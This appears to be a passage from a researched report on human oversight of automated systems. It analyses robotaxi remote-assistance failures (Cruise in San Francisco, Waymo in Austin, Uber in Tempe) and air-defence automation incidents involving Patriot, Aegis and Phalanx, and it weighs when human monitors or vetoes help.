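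The change also covers only power cuts. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 News, 2026) reports that Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, and that the mayor then asked for statewide standards. A state law requiring companies to connect emergency workers to a human operator within 30 seconds had been due to take effect three days earlier. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports a proposal for federal standards as well. Zoox told the senator that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and can call in more of them or offer fewer cars if they are overloaded. This remedy is more general because it does not depend on predicting the next emergency.

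### Keeping a monitor in the car

Some companies also keep a person in the car. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the front passenger seat. These monitors are on-scene operators, but they have no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's remote staff connect to a car only when its software or a rider requests help, so if the car fails and neither does, the monitor is the only employee likely to notice.

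Comparing the crash rates of fleets with and without monitors is a poor way to measure how much monitors help, because the fleets differ in nearly everything else too, including their sensors, software, streets, speeds and hours of work. The comparison also makes monitors look worse than they are, because a company is most likely to keep them while it still has doubts about its software. Suppose that one company's cars would crash ten times per million miles on their own, and that monitors prevent half of those crashes. If another company's cars crash four times per million miles without monitors, the monitored fleet still has the higher crash rate, at five per million miles.

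The effect of monitors is also hard to measure in small fleets. If monitors cut the rate from four crashes per million miles to two, a fleet that had driven half a million miles would average one crash with them and two without. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small.

Waymo's best-known safety figure is 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse over its first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The figure covers the whole service, including remote staff, so it cannot show what those staff contributed or what a monitor would have added.

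Motional's clean record on remote advice is harder to interpret because it often has a person on board too, who may have corrected bad advice before it led to a near miss. A fair test would put monitors in randomly chosen cars from one fleet, with the same software on the same streets, and count both crashes and the monitors' interventions. None of the seven replies includes this comparison.

### Who is responsible for the answer

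The companies agree that the car remains responsible for its driving, whatever the remote staff advise. Zoox assured the senator that its robotaxi would not act on advice that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", and the other companies gave similar assurances. Aurora and Waymo cite guidance from an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, under which remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed in 2025 that Waymo's programme follows this guidance. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedure, but it cannot show whether the guidance sets the right limits on remote assistance.

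Koopman's *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* rejects that line. He accepts that these people are not drivers in the usual sense, but says they do parts of a driver's job, such as judging whether a light is red. His *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* proposes replacing "driver" and "assistant" with six roles, each of which a person can fill on site or remotely. Most of the examples below apply his scheme to the companies above.

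| Role | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least part of the driving | Tesla employee moving a stuck car remotely |
| Supervisor | Watches, and steps in without waiting for a request | Safety driver |
| Decider | Answers a question or approves a plan when the system requests it | Waymo agent confirming that a car may cross a dark junction |
| Responder | Deals with an incident the system cannot handle | Waymo's team for collisions |
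| Standby | Stays ready to take on another role | Agent waiting in the pool |
| Maintainer | Keeps the equipment fit for use | Depot mechanic |

The dispute is mainly about deciders, the remote staff who answer a car's requests for a decision. Koopman argues that if the person's answer affects what the car does, the person has a duty to take care over it, and if it does not, there was no point in requesting it.

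The companies could argue that an answer from remote staff may change the car's route without changing its risk, because the car still refuses any unsafe path. That seems reasonable for advice about routes when the car can check the danger itself, as with the cyclist in Waymo's example. It seems much less reasonable for advice about what an object is or what a signal means. A car that sends a request because its software cannot tell whether a school bus is loading has no independent way to check the answer, unless the view improves in the meantime. In Austin, the car accepted the wrong answer and passed the bus.

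Koopman also objects to the claim that the computer is "responsible", since a computer is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care. He does not want the agent to take all the blame either, and thinks it unjust to scapegoat someone for a wrong answer if the company gave its staff poor procedures or more work than they could manage. He would leave the company and its suppliers to divide the liability among themselves, so that an injured person need not prove whether the human or the software was at fault. He would also let states and cities regulate every role, whatever level of automation the manufacturer claims.

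Missy Cummings of George Mason University also sees a need to regulate how companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). If regulators accept that remote staff who make decisions have safety duties, it is hard to defend letting companies decide entirely for themselves how those staff are licensed and trained and how many are on duty.

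## Driverless-car accident investigations

Accident investigators can often time a failure closely enough to show who could have noticed it, when, and what stopped them. Three well-documented American cases differ in where the human was. In San Francisco in 2023, the car was empty, and remote staff connected to it only after it had hit someone. In Austin in 2026, a car waited for a remote agent's answer. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a safety driver was at the wheel.

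### The car that moved again in San Francisco

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman crossing 5th Street against the signal. The collision threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on about 20 feet with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) sent California's utilities regulator two investigations it had commissioned. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the crash from the car's data, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel traced what Cruise's staff knew afterwards. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the two reports. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, because the company was trying to regain its regulators' trust.

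| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to move again |
| within 5 s | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car |
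| 5.8 s | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The car's software detected the collision but classified it as a side collision instead of a frontal one. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. After a side collision, Cruise's software was designed to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the spot as a stopping place.

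Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the usual sense, so this was a silent failure. A side camera showed the woman's legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify them as part of a person. The car stopped only because its left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, it could have gone on for up to 100 feet.

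### Who could have stopped it

The car stopped for only a twentieth of a second before its second movement, which was too short for anyone to veto it. With any of the connection delays that robotaxi companies have published, the car would have been moving again before a remote supervisor saw it stop.

The remote staff who connected within five seconds had at least 3.8 seconds before the car came to rest. According to a Cruise interviewer's notes, one of them saw the woman "flung onto hood of AV" and said, "You could see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". If they were watching live and had a stop command ready, they might have kept the car from dragging her the last few feet.

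The remote staff may not have been watching live. The car also sent them a three-second recording of the collision, and Koopman thinks they saw the woman on the bonnet in a delayed video. Luu, a blogger, transcribed many of the messages in Quinn Emanuel's report. In one, Cruise's chief operating officer told colleagues that the car had moved one or two car lengths before remote staff connected. He was repeating what he had heard in a meeting and may be wrong, but the five-second figure is still less certain than the times from the car's own data.

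A person in the car would have had a much better chance of preventing the dragging. Exponent concluded that an alert and attentive human driver would have known that some sort of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. That finding covers a human driver, not someone supervising a car that drives itself. Koopman goes further, arguing that a safety supervisor in the car could have prevented the dragging and arguably could have stopped the car before it touched the pedestrian.

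His claim about the dragging is convincing. The impact and the wheel passing over her must have jolted the car, so even a safety driver looking elsewhere would have had a strong cue. Exponent uses a reaction time of two to three seconds for an unexpected hazard at night. A safety driver who reacted to the impact that slowly would still have been braking within about 1.2 seconds of the car's second start, but the car kept going for seven seconds.

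It is less clear that a safety driver could have prevented the car's first impact with the pedestrian. Exponent thinks that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too, and by its figures only a driver at the very fast end of its range of reaction times would have avoided her. To avoid her completely, the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. A driver who took 2.0 seconds to react to the Nissan hitting her would have started braking 0.9 seconds before the impact, just in time, but one who took 2.2 seconds would have been too late. Some drivers would not have seen the Nissan hit her because of glare or the pillar beside the windscreen.

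The same figures show that the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the last moment for braking, which is ample time for a computer to react. Exponent's summary nevertheless suggests that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Koopman also points out that the driverless car had sped up by 8 mph while she was walking across its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone when it got there. A cautious safety driver might have braked at that point, several seconds before either car hit her.

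Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision before it moves. Giving staff this veto should be worth the delay, because the car blocks a lane only for a short time, while a wrong movement can cause terrible injuries. Koopman suspects that Cruise's design reflected complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking the streets.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica and stayed where it was. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had been travelling at 17 mph and stopped almost immediately after the impact. An agent in Novi called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb. The girl had minor injuries and had walked to the kerb herself, so the case does not show whether the agent would have noticed someone under the car.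 In San Francisco, a bystander called 911, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors contacted the emergency services.

### Six hours to learn what had happened

The first known message inside Cruise about the dragging came at 3:45 am, more than six hours after the crash, though several people working for the company had seen evidence of it long before then.

The remote staff in Arizona, who were contractors, had the earliest view. Quinn Emanuel found no indication that Cruise asked them what they had seen until an internal review on 10 and 12 October. Firefighters began using heavy rescue tools to free the woman at 9:40 pm, but at 9:49 pm Cruise's incident team rated the accident "Sev-1", its label for a minor collision.

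Koopman, relying on a passage in Quinn Emanuel's report, attributes this rating to information from the remote staff. The meeting notes behind that passage, as Luu transcribes them, are more ambiguous. According to the notes, the car moved because the accident was "Detected as a minor collision", which could equally describe how the software classified the accident. If so, nobody may have told the incident team that the accident was minor, and the rating remains unexplained.

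Cruise's support staff reached the scene within 10 to 15 minutes, and more arrived over the next half hour or so. One contractor took more than 100 photographs and videos. He saw blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and some of his shots from farther away showed a trail of blood along its path. This evidence was enough to show, without the car's data, that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

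Contractors normally uploaded such pictures to a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system. This time someone at Cruise told the contractor to bring his phone to the company's premises instead. He believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures reached a company database at 2:23 am. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 am, but it did not record who looked at which pictures.

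About 200 Cruise employees passed through an online "war room", where the main concern was press coverage that blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Their longest video lasted 14 seconds and ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. At 12:16 am, the communications team drafted a statement telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". A 45-second video that disproved this was ready at 2:14 am, but the system sent no notification until 6:28 am, after it had processed the rest of the car's data.

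In the 3:45 am message, Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, wrote that the car "drives forward another 1-2 car lengths" after stopping beside the Nissan. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been under the car, Wood replied, "I believe so". He had worked this out from the remote assistance centre's data, which had been available since shortly after the crash.

Some people may have known about the dragging earlier. Two interviewees remembered a war-room conversation about it, which one placed before 4 am, but neither could say who had taken part. Apart from the contractor's pictures, Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew on the night of the crash. Koopman notes that a statement about employees can easily mislead here, because the remote staff were contractors. Quinn Emanuel never interviewed the two remote contractors who described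 the collision. One declined and the other did not respond, so their accounts are recorded only in the Cruise interviewer's notes.

The person on the scene therefore had the clearest evidence, but it arrived more slowly than the car's data. The delay made no difference to the woman, since the car had stopped within nine seconds, but it could have affected other pedestrians because the rest of the fleet was running the same software. Early in the afternoon of 3 October, engineers asked whether to ground the fleet, and Cruise's leaders decided against it. The company recalled 950 vehicles a month later.

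Cruise's conduct after it learned of the dragging was a separate failure. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging by the morning of 3 October. In that day's meetings with regulators, Cruise's staff apparently played the full video, or tried to over a bad connection, and waited for questions instead of mentioning the dragging. After one meeting, according to Luu, a Cruise employee wrote to a colleague that none of the regulators had yet "really clued in" to the car's second movement. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which says it learned of the second movement from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

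### A wrong answer in Austin

In Austin on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus, then drove past it because of a remote agent's answer. The NTSB reconstructed the order of events from video. At about 7:55 am, in clear daylight, the bus stopped on an undivided road with two lanes in each direction. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo car sent a prompt to the remote assistance centre, and another car passed in the lane beside it. The agent, in Novi, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus, followed by the car behind it.

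Five human drivers did the same thing as the agent, even with the bus in front of them, and may have made the same mistake. They may not have noticed the signals, may not have known that the law applied to them, or may not have cared. The driver behind the Waymo car may have taken its departure as a sign that the way was clear. These five drivers are not a representative sample, though, and a trained safety driver with no other job might well have done better.

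The NTSB has not published what images the agent had, how long the answer took, or whether the stop arms were visible on the screen. These details matter because a blurred or badly angled picture would call for a better camera view, while haste might call for more staff. The prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?", may also have contributed because it combined two questions. A "No" could mean that the agent did not recognise a school bus or did not see its signals.

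Human approval is usually meant to stop a machine from doing something dangerous, but this car was already doing the safe thing. Its software was uncertain until the agent answered. A designer could have the car act at once on "Yes, stay", since a wrong answer would cause only a short delay, but require a second agent to agree before it acts on "No, go". The second agent would help less if both were looking at the same poor picture.

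Waymo had already recalled its cars, in December 2025, to correct how their software handled school buses, after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). By January the Austin school district had counted about two dozen. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that none involved a collision, and that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, considered its cars safer around school buses than human drivers.

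Waymo vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally. The NTSB is also examining a pass on 14 January, which involved a bus on a special-needs route, and later added one on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

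Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because schools were closed for the summer during part of that period and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

The recall may also have been the wrong remedy for what happened on 12 January. That morning's events fit the defect NHTSA describes, which could make cars pass a school bus after initially slowing or stopping, but the car went ahead after a remote agent answered its question. Better software for recognising buses would help only if it made the question unnecessary or overrode the answer. Neither Waymo nor the agencies have said how many of the other passes followed a remote agent's reply. If most did, Waymo should examine its staff's training, screens and prompts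 at least as closely as its software.

The NTSB has not yet announced a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put its release in 2027 or early 2028.

### A safety driver looking down in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber had put a safety driver in the car to take over in such situations. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline of the crash.

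| Time before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 s | Approaches at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the woman | Is looking down |
| 1.2 s | Determines that a collision is imminent | Is looking down |
| about 1 s | Does not brake hard | Looks up at the road |
| 0.02 s | Is still travelling at about 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The software tracked the woman for the full 5.6 seconds. It classified her first as a vehicle and at other times as an unknown object or a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and never predicted her path correctly. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software could no longer prevent the collision with the braking Uber allowed it to use. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe, and left such braking to the safety driver. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own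 collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

The safety driver was therefore the last safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had been looking down for long periods throughout the trip. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least hit her at a lower speed.

A rough calculation supports this. The car was a little over 100 metres away when its sensors detected her. A driver who took three seconds to react, the slow end of the range that Exponent used for San Francisco, would have travelled about 60 metres before braking. A hard stop from 45 mph takes roughly another 30 metres. The car would therefore have stopped before reaching her if the driver had seen her as early as the sensors did. The road had street lighting, but a human might have needed longer to see her in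 the dark.

The safety driver started to steer about a second after looking up, which is quick by any of the standards above. The problem was inattention, not slow reactions. The driver had every other advantage of being on the scene, and a better steering wheel or a louder engine would not have saved the woman.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. It called long visual distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which Parasuraman and others had found in experiments. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its safety drivers and the lack of an adequate way to counter complacency. Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB said that Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed, as did the pedestrian, who had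 taken drugs that can impair judgement.

A remote supervisor could have noticed the safety driver's inattention minutes before the crash. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, and Uber had a camera pointed at her. Anyone watching the video would have had time to see that she kept looking down and to call her or end the test, even with a half-second delay on the link. But Uber used the recordings only to check on drivers afterwards, and rarely. After the crash, it began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and put a second person back in the car.

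The Tempe crash also qualifies Koopman's argument for keeping safety drivers in Cruise's cars. A driver as distracted as the one in Tempe would not have seen the Nissan hit the woman in San Francisco, but would probably have felt the Cruise car run over her and might have stopped the dragging. Being in the car helps an inattentive driver only when the fault produces a cue they can notice without looking, such as a jolt or a noise.

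### Why three accidents cannot give a rate

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often safety drivers or remote staff fail, because investigators choose cases in which something went wrong. When a safety driver brakes in time, there is usually nothing to investigate. Comparing accident counts for cars with and without human monitors would not help either, because companies keep people in the cars they trust least.

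Even when the mileage is known, a single accident is weak evidence of the accident rate. According to Cruise, the San Francisco crash was the first in which one of its cars injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. If such injuries happen at random, one in five million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one in about 200 million miles to one in about 900,000. The figure also combines Cruise's miles with and without a safety driver, so it can't be used to compare the two.

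The Austin data don't show how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus and waited. Two dozen illegal passes would be a poor record in 100 encounters and a much better one in 10,000. Supporting Peña's claim that Waymo does better than human drivers requires that count for both. The cameras on the buses can't provide it because they are meant to photograph vehicles that fail to stop.

A single case can still refute a claim that something never happens. The industry guidance that Waymo follows excludes safety-critical functions from remote assistance. That is hard to reconcile with a case in which a remote agent's answer led a car to pass a bus that was picking up children. Uber designed its system on the assumption that a person in the driver's seat would brake when the software did not. To find out how often such assumptions hold, companies would have to count the faults their staff catch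 as well as the ones they miss.

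## Air defence crews with seconds to decide

Defence against incoming missiles, rockets and drones is the strongest case for letting a machine fire without waiting for a person. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, slightly slower than sound, covers 5 kilometres in less than 17 seconds. If a ship's radar first picks it up at that distance, detection, identification, the decision to fire and the interception must all happen within that time.

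The crew gets only part of that time. Suppose the radar needs 3 seconds to establish a track, and the ship's missile averages 500 metres per second and must hit the attacker at least 1 km away. The attacker reaches that point after 13.3 seconds, and the defending missile takes 2 seconds to get there, so it must launch within 11.3 seconds. That leaves the crew about 8 seconds to identify the attacker and decide. If the captain wants time for a second shot, the first must hit farther out, say at 2.5 km. It must then launch within 3.3 seconds, which leaves the crew a third of a second. Drivers in the takeover experiments needed an average of 2.7 seconds just to resume control of a car.

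Some targets give crews more time to decide. A sea-skimming missile comes over the horizon of a ship's radar at roughly 25 km, and a propeller-driven attack drone flies at only about 50 metres per second.

| Target | Speed | First seen at | Time until it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile seen late | 300 m/s | 5 km | 17 s |
| Cruise missile at the radar horizon | 300 m/s | 25 km | 83 s |
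| Supersonic anti-ship missile at the radar horizon | 900 m/s | 25 km | 28 s |
| Propeller-driven drone seen late | 50 m/s | 5 km | 100 s |
| Propeller-driven drone | 50 m/s | 25 km | more than 8 min |

Late sightings and near misses do happen, though. In January 2024 a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the gun that is the ship's last line of defence shot it down. At 300 metres per second, the missile would have covered the remaining distance in about five seconds.

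### What the crew does and what the machine does

The gun on the Gravely was a Phalanx, which fires up to 75 rounds a second and has its own radar and computer. These search for targets, calculate from a target's speed and path whether it threatens the ship, aim the gun, and check whether the target is gone. In the manual setting, the gun tracks the target but fires only when an operator presses a button. In the automatic setting, it fires by itself, so the crew's main decision is when to switch it on. An operator can still order it to hold fire, but may have only a second or two to do so.

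A Phalanx can also shoot at the wrong target. In February 1991 Iraq fired an anti-ship missile towards the battleship USS Missouri, which released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. A Phalanx in automatic mode on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri with four rounds.

Aegis, the combat system on many American cruisers and destroyers, links a ship's radar and computers to its long-range missiles. Crews usually run it in a setting that requires a human order for each launch. In its most automatic setting, Aegis fires at any tracked object that fits criteria the captain has approved, such as speed, height and direction, unless someone stops it. The captain therefore decides before the attack, possibly hours before, and judges a class of targets rather than a particular one.

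Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system, and is ground-based. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' work on the system, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, so the operator is on the loop. In both modes the operator can abort the missile in flight. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode has few points at which an operator can influence the computer's choice of targets without taking over the whole engagement.

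### How Patriot crews came to rely on automatic fire

Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s that was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once a person had given permission to start, Safeguard's computer controlled most of the battle. That made sense at such heights, where almost anything on the radar would be an enemy warhead. Patriot covers lower airspace, where friendly aircraft also fly, and Hawley's early studies found its software too "brittle" for ambiguous cases. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode.

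In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to handle each step themselves, so crews switched to automatic mode. There were reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no shoot-downs, and the Army came home very confident in the system. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode. A member of the team that investigated the 2003 accidents later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

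In Patriot's deadliest failure of 1991, the system failed to track an Iraqi missile that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery there had been running for about 100 hours, and a small timing error had grown to a third of a second, so the software looked for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. The crew had no target to approve, so no form of human approval would have helped.

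### The two aircraft shot down in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 22 March 2003 one hit a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and on 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, according to FlightGlobal (2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counts a third incident, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

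The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew thought they were the target. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report recorded at the time that US Central Command said the crew had followed the rules and blamed a fault in the Tornado's identification-friend-or-foe (IFF) transponder, which answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly. This explanation is too narrow, because the Defense Science Board found that the IFF system in general had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

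After the first accident, commanders wanted targets checked again before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which stopped the system from firing. According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised several batteries, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the system was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none and homed in on the F/A-18.

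The commanders' standby arrangement nominally gave the director a veto over firing, but they had not made it obvious which action would lift that veto. Under the arrangement, ordering the launchers ready amounted to deciding to fire, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts they knew an aircraft was there. If he is right, a few more seconds looking at the same display would probably not have saved the pilot. Somebody would have had to compare the false track with another radar's picture. The Defense Science Board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone", and found that the links between air defence systems were too poor to make such comparisons routine.

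### Why a rare error caused so many wrong shots

Patriot also fired on all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board rates eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths, though a slower procedure might have let one through.

But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the targets it classified as missiles would be friendly aircraft. In reality, two of the 11 engagements (18%) were wrong, although only about one sortie in 20,000 was wrongly engaged.

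That percentage matters for the earlier rule about when a veto is worthwhile. In that rule, the chance that an action is wrong should be the chance that a *shot* is wrong, which can be high even if the software rarely errs. On the 2003 figures, a crew that caught half of the wrong shots would save one aircraft in every 11 engagements. That large benefit would disappear if hesitation let even one missile hit a place like the barracks in Dhahran. The balance also changes during a war, because most fast tracks may be hostile in the first hour of a mass attack, while a week later almost all of them may be friendly aircraft returning home.

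The Defense Science Board similarly concluded, though without calculations, that a largely automatic procedure run by operators trained to trust the software would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq in 2003.

### What the Army changed

As a first remedy after the second accident, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units fired no more shots in that campaign, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley points out that a crew often has no time to ask for permission when a ballistic missile is incoming, so the rule took Patriot "out of the fight". The Air Force still held this authority when he wrote in 2017.

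The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the IFF system, improving the picture that air defence units share, and giving operators more control. It also proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft, so that crews would face fewer hard decisions. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), distinguishes three ways of controlling an autonomous weapon: restricting what it may do, restricting the environment in which people use it, and having somebody supervise it. A corridor falls under the first two, so it does not depend on how alert an operator is at the critical moment.

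Hawley is more doubtful about giving operators more control. In his experience, a poorly trained crew makes an automated system "de facto" fully automatic, whatever the rules require. The general who asked for his study had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at watching for so long and then immediately understanding a situation, and he calls it unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

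He still recommends better training, with difficult cases instead of rote drills, so that crews learn when to distrust the system. The Army began teaching operators to question the system's classifications and added incidents like those of 2003 to their training. But it did not make training much longer, and crew members still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes kept occurring in tests, especially when events did not go as scripted.

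These tests are the best evidence on the remedies, and the results are discouraging. But the Army never tried as much training as Hawley wanted, so the tests do not show that training fails. Hawley does not want to abolish the automatic mode. He writes that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insist on checking too much. US policy also makes an exception for this situation, allowing supervised automatic defence against sudden attacks.

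### A human decision on correct data

In the worst accident of this kind, the machine's data were right and people decided to fire. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. Seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. Members of the crew identified it as an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship. After repeated radio warnings went unanswered, the captain gave permission to fire. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed and blamed the misreading largely on stress and the crew's expectation of an attack, which led them to interpret new information to fit the threat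 they believed in.

Seven minutes is 25 times as long as the warning in the 5 km example. More time might not have helped the crew, who were becoming surer of a wrong answer. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides was following the same aircraft and did not consider it a threat.

The Vincennes shootdown is evidence that a human decision does not make air defence safe, but it does not show that Aegis would have done better alone. In its automatic setting, Aegis would have applied whatever criteria the captain had entered, which might not have excluded a climbing airliner. The system had good data, but the people using it were not solely at fault. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so somebody had to read the figures from a small display and call them out. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, concludes that flaws in software development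 and procurement contributed to both the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot cases.

### The jet that USS Gettysburg shot down

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's jets had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had replied with drones and anti-ship missiles. The Gettysburg's crew mistook two F/A-18s coming in to land for more missiles and fired at both. Two people ejected from the first jet before it was hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation.

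The crew had much worse information than the crew of the Vincennes. The IFF equipment had been failing on and off, and the people on watch did not know it was not working. Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft was already back on the carrier. The system showed the two jets as "unknown", not "hostile".

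The investigators nevertheless judged the captain's decision wrong given all the information he had. He had lost his grasp of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was supposed to defend.

After the first report of an engagement, the carrier group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes. The delay may have had less effect than its length suggests, because the Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute and only a very quick order could have prevented the second. But the crew had also targeted a third jet, and there was no guarantee that it would be spared. According to TWZ, some calls to cease fire were ignored or went unheard.

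The Navy's official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives three causes for the accident: too little training together, poor cohesion in the carrier group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning crew members who challenge a doubtful decision. It does not mention the equipment, but officials told reporters, including TWZ's, that the IFF fault affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the accident on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Both sets of causes were probably necessary, because working IFF would have identified the jets, and a crew that knew the IFF was broken should have been slower to fire.

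### Friendly fire in 2026

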